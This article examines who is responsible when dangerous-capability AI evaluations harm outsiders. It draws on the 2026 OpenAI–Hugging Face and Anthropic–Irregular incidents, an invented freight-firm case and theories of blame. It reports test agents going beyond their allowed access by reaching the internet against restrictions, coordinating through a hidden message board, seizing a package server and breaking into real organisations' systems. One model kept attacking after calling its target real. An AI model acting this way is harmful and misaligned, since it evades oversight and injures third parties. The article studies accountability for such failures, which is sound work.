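# Responsibility for dangerous AI evaluations among those who order or approve them

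## What a dangerous evaluation is and who takes part in ordering one

A dangerous capability evaluation, or "dangerous evaluation", tests whether an AI model has abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies that build large AI models run these tests, usually before release, and testers often remove the model's usual safeguards first. The engineer who starts the test is rarely the person who wanted it. Other people choose the task, approve the test and set the date, and the engineer may work for a different company. In 2026, models under test acted against real organisations and people who had no part in the testing, and the question of how far those who order or approve a test are responsible for such harm became a practical one.

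### Why developers run these tests, and why they switch safeguards off

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) was an early argument for such tests. General-purpose models often show abilities that their developers did not foresee, so a company could unintentionally train a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design. As a rule of thumb, the paper treated a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it acted against its developers' intentions. Very few tests at the time aimed at risks on that scale. Today developers use the results to decide what to fix and when to release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), if a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, its developer might make it decline certain tasks for the general public. If a model behaves badly, its developer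 might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

These tests measure a model's potential for harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for running them, defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an adversary along a path to misuse. Whether harm occurs also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters screen the output. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is how inclined it is to do it. It also states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it would give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. A dangerous evaluation that finds no harmful ability is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds it, which matters to anyone deciding whether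 a particular test is worth its risk.

Evaluators remove safeguards because a model that fails a hacking task with them on may have lacked the skill, or a safeguard may have stopped it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the protections on a released product can hide the full extent of a model's abilities. The test then gives a false negative, missing a danger that exists. OpenAI gives the same reason in its 2026 technical report on an intrusion by its models into the AI platform Hugging Face. It runs ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, without the classifiers (separate programs that block high-risk requests) used in its public products, to estimate the most that the model can do.

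Running a test with "safeguards off" involves several separate choices, each made by somebody, and these choices vary between tests. In the tests that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, the models ran without classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works under what its *Incident Report* (2026) calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. OpenAI, whose models were among those AISI tested, explains that internet access let the agents find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's.

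### Why the test is itself a hazard

In a hacking test the model works as an agent, taking one step after another towards a goal with tools such as a command line, a browser and a program that installs software. In a common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator sets up a fictional scenario on a small network, hides secret information (the "flag") on one machine, and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it by whatever method works. Safety then depends on containment, the technical measures that should keep the model away from real systems and people.

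Test environments are seldom completely sealed, because an agent needs a working computer and the computer's software has to come from somewhere. OpenAI's test environment let some agents fetch software packages through an internal server and gave others filtered access to web pages. The company describes its controls as a balance between security and utility, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. If any such route leads outside, the agent is still under instruction to break in, and it may try to break into whatever it finds there. The agent also cannot easily tell a real target from a fake one, because evaluators deliberately make the fakes realistic.

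Anthropic says that testing a model without the safeguards of the released product is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found in its own incidents. Whoever removes them must rely mostly on containment. How strong the containment must be depends on how capable the model is, which nobody knows until the test is over. Some failures don't involve an escape. Scientific American reported that AISI's agents did not break out of anything, because the institute had chosen to give them internet access.

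When an evaluator tests biological knowledge only by questioning a model without safeguards and grading its answers, the main danger is that someone will leak or misuse those answers.

### The chain from commissioner to operator

Taking a test from an idea to its first run involves several roles. Job titles vary by company, and one person may fill two or three of these roles, but the same decisions recur.

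| Role | What the role controls | What its holder typically knows |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner: the organisation that wants the test and pays for it or supplies the model | Whether the test happens at all, which version of the model the testers get, the budget | Why it needs the result; less about the machines on which an outside test runs |
| Specifier: the person who decides the content of the test | Task, model, tools, safeguards and limits | How strong the model is likely to be and why each safeguard is off; not always how the network was in fact set up |
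| Approver: the person or body whose consent the test needs | Yes, no, or yes on conditions | What stands in the written request, and what depends on the result |
| Scheduler: the person who decides when the test runs | Start date, number of runs at once, restart after a halt | Deadlines and staffing; seldom the technical detail |
| Supervisor: a person with authority over the operators | Orders to start, change or stop the work | Whatever alerts and doubts the staff pass upwards |
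| Operator: the person or team that runs the test | Settings on the day, the start itself, the first look at the logs | How the environment behaves in practice; often not who weighed the risk, or how |

An organisation may also give these people stop authority, the power to accept risks, or both. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a test without asking anyone else first. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone entitled to make it, to go ahead despite a stated remaining risk. An approver who signs a request that states no remaining risk has consented, but has not accepted a risk in this sense.

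Whoever commissions an evaluation often also controls much of how it is done. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the leading developers largely dictate what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public, because they control the data, the logs and access to the model. Time is the clearest example. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but received four and cut the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An outside evaluator, a separate organisation that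 builds or runs a test for a developer, may therefore be working on terms it would not have chosen.

The developer does not always know everything about an evaluation. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, note that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes blurred, and those involved can miss important facts. In Anthropic's incidents, the company's prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines in its partner's test environment had a live connection. Anthropic says neither organisation knew this. Facts can also be missed within a single company. OpenAI reports that when its staff responded to an earlier compromise of the package server, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were using the server to exchange messages.

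### An invented case

A developer is preparing to release a new model. Its research lead specifies a hacking test in which the model gets a command line and attack tools, its refusals and classifiers are turned off, and the target is a fictional company's network. The lead writes "no internet access" in the specification but doesn't say who should check this. A vice-president reads a two-page summary and approves the test. A programme manager then moves the test a week earlier to keep the release on schedule, and asks for two hundred runs at once over a weekend.

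An outside contractor has built the test network, and the contractor's engineer starts the runs on Friday evening. One machine can still reach the internet. On Saturday, after failing to get into the fictional company, the model finds a real freight firm, enters through a weak password and copies its customer records. The engineer notices unusual traffic that night. He isn't sure the contract allows him to halt a client's test, so he sends an e-mail, which the developer's staff read on Monday.

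### Four senses of "responsible"

Who is responsible for the loss of the freight firm's records depends on which sense of "responsible" is meant. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses, adapting a scheme of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

The broadest kind of responsibility is causal, and it settles little by itself. A person is causally responsible for an event if he or she was a cause of it, not necessarily the only or most important one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing this by asking whether the person's act was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the event. The conditions for the break-in include an unguarded model, attack tools, an open route, an instruction to attack, and a start. Without the specification, the remaining conditions would not have been sufficient. The same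 is true of the approval, if the test really could not have run without it. The programme manager is also causally responsible because these particular runs took place on her order, although a test one week later with the same open route might have ended the same way. The person who left the route open may be causally responsible too.

Role responsibility is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and the moral and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues hold that an organisation should state such a duty clearly, fit it to the context, make sure that the holder can perform it, and keep it from conflicting with the holder's other duties. Their example is an engineer whose order to deliver on time conflicts with the duty to deliver something safe. The programme manager would be in the same position if she also had to confirm containment. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper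 on safety-critical AI systems, lists ways the assignment of a duty can go wrong: nobody has the duty, two people have it, or nobody told the person who has it. In the invented case, nobody had the duty to check the connection.

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when they are a fit target of blame or praise for it, whatever the law says. Porter and colleagues first attribute an outcome to a person who was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, was not acting in ignorance, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To be blamed, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. Including general care matters because, if only assigned duties counted, a company could make its managers blameless by never writing their duties down. The condition about knowledge is the hardest to apply to the vice-president,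 because a two-page summary may leave her honestly ignorant of things she ought to have asked about.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. In common-law countries, the usual route to compensation is negligence, which requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Crimes generally require forbidden conduct and intention, knowledge or recklessness. Someone can be liable without deserving blame, or deserve blame without being liable. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* points out that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The standard example is an employer who must pay for an employee's wrong. The developer might therefore owe the freight firm money even if no manager deserves blame,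 and a careless vice-president might deserve blame but owe nothing.

Porter and colleagues argue that people can be responsible for their decisions and omissions as well as for consequences. These decisions include approving a system and accepting a risk. A reckless approval is open to criticism even if the weekend passes without incident, though on their account liability requires actual harm. The model was a cause of the break-in, but on their account it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person, so an inquiry has to look beyond the model.

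### The positions in dispute

Some would blame the operator, who was closest to the test and could have ended it on Saturday night. Porter and colleagues think that whenever an AI system fails, people are tempted to make the nearest human a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame for faults higher up. They cite the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company.

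Others would blame the approver, because the test needed her consent and she could have refused it or attached conditions.

Another view is that the company alone should be held responsible, since it set the deadline, divided up the knowledge and stood to gain from the release. Anthropic wrote after its own incidents that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This statement was about repairs, made under a practice of reviewing failures without assigning blame, and does not establish who was at fault.

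The remaining position is that nobody is to blame, because nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident", which fits this view but does not prove it, since an unprecedented event can still be foreseeable.

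## Who decided what in the test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models being tested had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. The main evidence on who decided what is the companies' own accounts, one outside review of the OpenAI case, and letters from members of the US Congress. These sources are enough to date several moments when someone could have prevented or limited the harm, but seldom enough to identify that person.

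### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face began in runs of ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using to test two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale to the public. The other was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. OpenAI calls the work "routine testing". It meant the agents to stay off the internet and work separately, but many of them went online and worked together.

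The earliest warning came six weeks before the July tests, while OpenAI was training new research models. On 26 May, agents reached the internet despite the company's restrictions. Around the same time, an internal team noticed instances of this and saw an agent using an internal package server to exchange notes with other agents. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, or whether anyone considered stopping the training. In its summary of findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI was already familiar with agents cheating on their tasks, and the team may have seen this as another case, but the company has not offered that explanation.

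A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity the next day. The responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This is the easiest human decision in OpenAI's account to examine, because the people who made it knew which test was responsible and roughly what the agents were doing. They apparently did not know how far the agents had got, since OpenAI dates the discovery of the administrator-level compromise to 5 July. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else could have ordered a stop, but OpenAI does not say who received the advice, what reasons came with it, or whether the engineers running the test took part in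 the discussion.

The run went on for another week. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the package server down, and on 5 July responders found the compromise after a further alert. Staff took the server offline that day, preserved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they blocked the weakness they had found, restricted what agents could request, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

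Somebody must have decided on that restart, or earlier set a rule that allowed it, but OpenAI does not say who. The restart followed a repair, so it would be unfair to call it a decision to ignore the compromise. The problem is what the decision-makers knew. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board, although an internal team had seen it in late May and the responders of 27 June had also identified it. OpenAI had also trained the research model while agents could reach the message board and the internet. Leaders who knew all this would have had reason to ask whether the agents would look for another way out, as well as whether the known one was closed.

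The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after the restart, and set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the agents' messages and transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report, states that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart, including additional batches on 10 and 11 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents from the later batches joined it, so launching those batches made the attack larger, although whoever launched them had no warning that an attack was under way.

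Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account belonging to a customer of another firm, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

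OpenAI learned of the breach a week later and largely by accident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an alert, and staff investigating it found stolen Hugging Face credentials. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realised that they were probably looking at the same incident.

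According to OpenAI's summary, it first stopped individual runs on 19 July. On 20 July, about eight weeks after the internal team's first sighting, it blocked ExploitGym from running at all. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

Some outsiders suspect that more people at OpenAI knew before the restart. In a letter to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites independent researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI learned of the posts by June and cut off access. If they are right, the company had another reason to be cautious on 7 July. This evidence is second-hand, and OpenAI's published timeline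 has no entry about the site.

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reading transcripts of its past cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day, after finding runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, four of them at the same organisation. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run cybersecurity tests.

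In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. It then used credentials stolen there to gain further access. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

According to Anthropic's account, Irregular invented the fictional target companies, one of which had the same name as a real website. In its prompt, Anthropic wrongly told the model that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic also reports that neither organisation properly checked every route to the internet before the tests began or watched the logs closely enough to catch the problem.

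Anthropic's account is vague about why the connection was live, which is the decisive point. Anthropic attributes it to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and elsewhere in the same post to a "misconfiguration". A misconfiguration is a mistake an operator makes in setting up machines. A misunderstanding between two organisations usually goes back to whoever agreed the terms, because each side believed something false about the other's work. Anthropic does not say what each side believed, which of them configured the machines, or whether anyone was responsible for confirming that the connection was closed. The invented case of the freight firm has a similar gap.

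The warnings were in transcripts that nobody had read closely, and nobody at either organisation appears to have received a warning and dismissed it. In all four runs against the same organisation, the model's written reasoning at some point described the target as real, and the model carried on. An engineer reading along could have stopped the model. The only model that stopped on its own, an internal research model, did so after it had broken in. The earliest incidents date from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed.

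Anthropic identified the three incidents on Friday 24 July. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. Without Anthropic's search, the harm might never have come to light, which counts in the company's favour. The number of known incidents therefore depends on which companies have searched and how thoroughly.

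Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and set-up around a model, so Anthropic is attributing most of the fault to work that people did. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the model, but the open connection and the false statement in the prompt support it. The older model's behavior supports it less well, because that model persisted after describing its target as real. When Anthropic published, Irregular was still investigating, and Anthropic was arranging for METR to review the case.

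### Tests by the UK institute and by Meta

The internet access in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs was deliberate, so whoever specified the test is responsible for that choice. An inquiry would start with whether the access was justified and what limits applied to it. OpenAI later explained what the access was for, but this does not show that the company agreed to it before the tests began.

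Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models, too, had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Who held which role

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases have the fullest published accounts. In the table, "not public" means the company's own review does not identify the person or body concerned.

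| Role | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Anthropic's tests with Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Specified it | OpenAI, using a benchmark that others had built; individuals not public | Irregular chose the fictional targets and Anthropic wrote the prompt; individuals not public |
| Approved it | Not public | Not public |
| Scheduled or restarted it | Restarted on 7 July; who decided is not public | Not public |
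| Ran it | OpenAI staff; individuals not public | Irregular helps to run some of Anthropic's tests; who ran these six is not public |
| Received a warning | An internal team in late May; on-call staff on 27 June; incident-response leaders on 5 July, who did not know of the message board | Nobody before 23 July, as far as Anthropic reports |
| Could have stopped it | On-call staff gave advice on stopping; who had the final say is not public | Anthropic, which halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July; whether Irregular could have halted a run by itself is not public |

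The row on stopping is hard to fill in for OpenAI because there is no statement of who had the authority to stop the test on 27 June. The company plainly had the means, since its staff took a server offline within a day on 5 July and blocked the whole test on 20 July. OpenAI now promises clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests the old rules were unclear, although staff may have known them and failed to use them.

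### What the reviews omit about people

Neither company names a person or committee that approved the tests. OpenAI refers to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders responsible for incident detection and response", but describes none of them as having approved the tests. It also describes two bodies that might have had a role in the decision. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, assesses the abilities of advanced models and the adequacy of safeguards, and advises the company's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety practices. OpenAI says both reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but does not say whether either had considered the research model, the tests or the restart beforehand.

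Someone may have approved these particular runs. Or OpenAI may have had a standing approval for routine tests, or no approval step for internal research at all. If someone approved these runs specifically, the question is how well that person judged the risk. Otherwise, the focus shifts to whoever designed the process, and the staff who started the runs may have followed every rule they had.

OpenAI explains the omission by saying that its report covers "the technical lessons learned". It says it is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, so an account of the human decisions may still follow. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it wrote "should have". Only the summary's wording implies that some person or procedure fell short, rather than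 just that a better outcome was possible.

Engineers commonly review failures without assigning blame, as Anthropic does, so that people who might otherwise protect themselves will give a full account. This is a reasonable way to find out what to repair, but it leaves outsiders without the information they would need to judge anyone's conduct. A review can describe which roles made which decisions without naming anyone, but Anthropic's post describes those decisions only in part.

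The outside review of the OpenAI case could not establish who decided what, because it examined the models' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read date from 7 July or later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which matches the transcripts they read more closely than the period OpenAI set.

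Either way, the internal team's observation in late May and the response of 19 and 20 July fell outside the review's dates. The review also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fell within the dates, but the reviewers asked about what the agents did, how they cooperated and how they reasoned. An inquiry into human decisions would have needed interviews with the responders and their managers, as well as their internal messages.

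The review had limited independence. The reviewers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the work. The reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, but they stand by their findings.

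The name of whoever wrote the agents' instructions is also missing from the record. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it used. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use as they are or change, so without the actual text, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its staff limited what the agents were allowed to attack.

### What the critics ask, and how the companies answer

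Criticism of OpenAI's disclosures began within days. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and the release of the details so that others in the industry could study them (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued in an open letter to Congress that the incident "arose from decisions OpenAI made" in developing and testing its system.

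According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report and said that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The investigation was a fair reason to wait in July, but it became a weaker one after the report appeared and did not include the decisions.

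In a letter of 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) told Altman that OpenAI's answers to an earlier set of questions were insufficient. Some of his questions came close to asking who approved the tests. He asked who had classified the models under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, when, and at what level. The framework is the company's policy for grading dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they require, and Casar also asked whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. An answer would identify at least one person or body that had assessed the danger beforehand, or establish that nobody had. He also asked about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests, and said no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied those reports.

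Casar writes that OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company allowed testing to continue each time. This is accurate for June, but in July OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests and repaired the server before resuming them. Casar also complains that OpenAI gave "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" for the outside review. He is right about the length and the limits, but the reviewers were more positive. OpenAI had planned for two days, invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

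In a letter asking the Speaker of the House to hold hearings, Casar objected that Anthropic had failed to detect its incidents for months. Anthropic concedes most of this, since it lists closer monitoring and more thorough reading of transcripts among the things that could have helped.

In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asks when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, what part it has played since, and whether the company rejected any of its recommendations. The first answer matters most for the restart, because the committee could have objected if it heard of the June compromise before 7 July, but not if it heard only on 20 July. He also asks for a list of every earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment, and cites a Time magazine report in which an OpenAI employee says that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If true,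 this counts against the claim that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, has made the broadest demand. In the second week of September he opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents on the incident and its internal policies. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, report that he called the company "reckless" for not acting more drastically once staff knew that agents were misbehaving, and objected that it had "redacted many important details" in its report. He also wants OpenAI to explain its leaders' decisions, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

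Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, argues that OpenAI's own account contains the evidence for the charge of recklessness, because an internal team had seen the forbidden activity in May and testing still resumed in July. The charge is easier to support for 27 June, when the staff who advised against stopping knew that agents were using the server to move through the network. For 7 July, it depends on what the people who allowed the restart had heard and whether they had asked. Internal messages would settle much of this, and Hawley has asked for them. The Alabama attorney general has also sent OpenAI a subpoena.

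METR wants independent investigations of future incidents to go deeper. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes proposed questions about which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The answers would help explain why a model acted as it did. Investigators would also have to ask for the approvals and the messages between staff to learn who accepted the risk of testing it.

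In response to Hawley's announcement, an OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" on what happened and what it had learned. The report gives times to the minute for many of the agents' actions, but it does not identify who allowed the tests to resume on 7 July.

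## Whether someone who did not run the test can be to blame

A person who ordered or approved a dangerous evaluation can be to blame for the harm it causes, even though someone else ran it. They are blamed for their own conduct, such as writing a specification that made nobody responsible for a check, or signing off without asking any questions. How much blame is fair depends on what they contributed, how much choice they had, and what they knew or should have found out.

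### The conditions of blame

The political theorist Dennis Thompson has written about failures in government since 1980. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) uses much the same conditions as Porter and colleagues (causation, choice and knowledge) and examines how they work inside large organisations.

The causal condition is easy to meet, since in any large undertaking the outcome would have been different without the acts of many people. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) give the example of police marksmen who caused a barrister's death but were not legally responsible, because they fired in reasonable defence of themselves or others. To single out one cause as important, Thompson looks at what we expect of a person in that position. An oil executive's neglect may have contributed less to a spill than the rig crew's mistakes, yet it can be among the most important causes if it was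 a dereliction of duty. It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly, because it is much easier to say who omitted the usual precautions in drilling the well than who caused "the environmental harm" of a spill.

Control comes in degrees. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, is in the same position. Having limited options reduces what we can blame officials for, but it does not excuse the choice they did make. Thompson gives the example of a regulator who perhaps had to permit riskier deep-water drilling but could have insisted on more spending on safety.

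Ignorance excuses someone only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. For Thompson, an executive can be to blame for a subordinate's mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong reasons to finish quickly. What someone should have known also depends on when they approved the test. Anyone who approved a hacking test in August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents, had much better reason to ask about containment than someone who approved one in March.

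### The research lead, the vice-president, the programme manager and the engineer

In the invented case, the research lead specified a model without refusals or classifiers and gave it attack tools, so the lead knew that containment was the only protection left. Writing "no internet access" into the specification showed some care, but it also means the lead cannot claim that an open connection was unforeseeable. The lead's fault was not assigning anyone to check that the connection was closed, which would have taken one more line in the specification. In the lead's favour, it is reasonable to expect a contractor to build what the specification describes.

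The vice-president could have refused, asked a question or attached a condition. Whether she is to blame for not doing so depends on what was in the two-page summary. If it mentioned that the safeguards were off, a competent approver would have asked what kept the model away from real systems and who had confirmed it. If whoever wrote the summary hid this, much of the blame shifts to them. She would be more to blame if she preferred short summaries because they let her say later that she had not known.

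The programme manager's decision to move the test forward by a week probably changed little, because nobody had planned a check that the earlier date could have displaced. Her request for two hundred runs over a weekend is harder to defend, because it gave the model many more chances to find the open route when the fewest people were watching. She could have foreseen that without technical training, but only if she knew that this was a hacking test with an unguarded model, and schedulers often don't know that.

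The engineer started the runs, but on Friday he had no reason to think the network was open, unless checking it was his job. By Saturday night he had a reason to worry. Halting would have lost the client some computing time, but carrying on might injure a stranger, so he should probably have halted first and argued about the contract afterwards. The model may already have copied the records by the time he noticed the traffic. In that case his delay added to whatever came later and meant the freight firm heard about the theft later than it could have, but it did not contribute to the theft.

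On these facts, the lead is more to blame than the engineer. So is the vice-president, if her summary included the fact that the safeguards were off. The contractor's staff who left one machine connected may also be to blame, but the case doesn't include details of how that happened.

### Many hands

Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He argued that two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he describes the ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and thereby cuts short the search for those at fault. Blaming only the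 organisation makes its members all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did.

Even a careful inquiry may not find enough individual blame to match the harm. The faults in the freight case are an unassigned check, an unasked question, a badly chosen weekend and an e-mail sent instead of a halt. None is monstrous, and even together they may seem too small for the loss of a company's customer records. Thompson accepts that in such cases the harm can exceed the sum of what the individuals did wrong. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, are less pessimistic, and call it "too quick" to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the opposite worry, that holding a whole group responsible may be unjust to members who did not directly cause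 the harm. An approver can be to blame for her own part even if nobody, or only the company, is responsible for the whole harm, so this dispute matters less for judging her than it might seem.

Thompson responds to the remainder by asking who designed the organisation. Somebody at the developer created, or failed to change, a procedure under which a two-page summary was enough and nobody confirmed containment. That person may be more to blame than a vice-president who followed the procedure faithfully. Thompson admits that looking for designers can lead back to the problem of many hands, because procedures develop over years and some of the people who made them have left. He therefore wants organisations to name in advance particular people who must monitor the structure and fix it.

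This matters for how companies investigate themselves. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this decision weakened the commission's recommendations. For instance, the commission wrote that "information was not shared", so a reader who wanted to redesign the agencies could not tell whose job to change. He insists on knowing who decided what and which alternatives they had, but not on punishment. The same objection applies to the reviews that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

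Responsibility is harder to assign when the people involved work for different companies. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) draws on Cobbe, Veale and Singh's idea of an "accountability horizon", which means that each company in a supply chain sees little beyond its immediate partners. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess what an AI system can do in an attack belongs to whoever controls the system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In the settings they studied, that was the party who built the software around the model. In the freight case, the research lead chose the model and its tools while the contractor built the network, so by this criterion both organisations had something to assess, and neither could do it well without the other.

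### Taking part in another person's wrong

Some philosophers instead assess the approver's responsibility in terms of complicity. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), begins with harms to which no single person makes a difference. Dresden would still have burned in February 1945 if any one airman had stayed at home. Kutz concludes that people who take part in a group's act, intending to do their share, are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference their own part made.

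Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put more weight on causes in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They hold that an act is complicit only if it at least potentially contributes to another person's wrong. The contributor's blame depends on how bad that wrong was, how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose, and whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew that what she contributed to was wrong. It also depends on how central her contribution was, how close it was to the wrong, whether anyone could have reversed it, and what part she had in the planning.

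Complicity requires a wrongdoer, and the model cannot be one if, as Porter and colleagues hold, it is not a moral agent. The wrong in the freight case would then have to be a person's, and the best candidate is setting an attacking model to work without confirming that it could not reach outsiders. The vice-president can be complicit only if somebody was at fault in that. She may then be more than an accomplice, because her consent to the test was part of the decision to expose outsiders to it.

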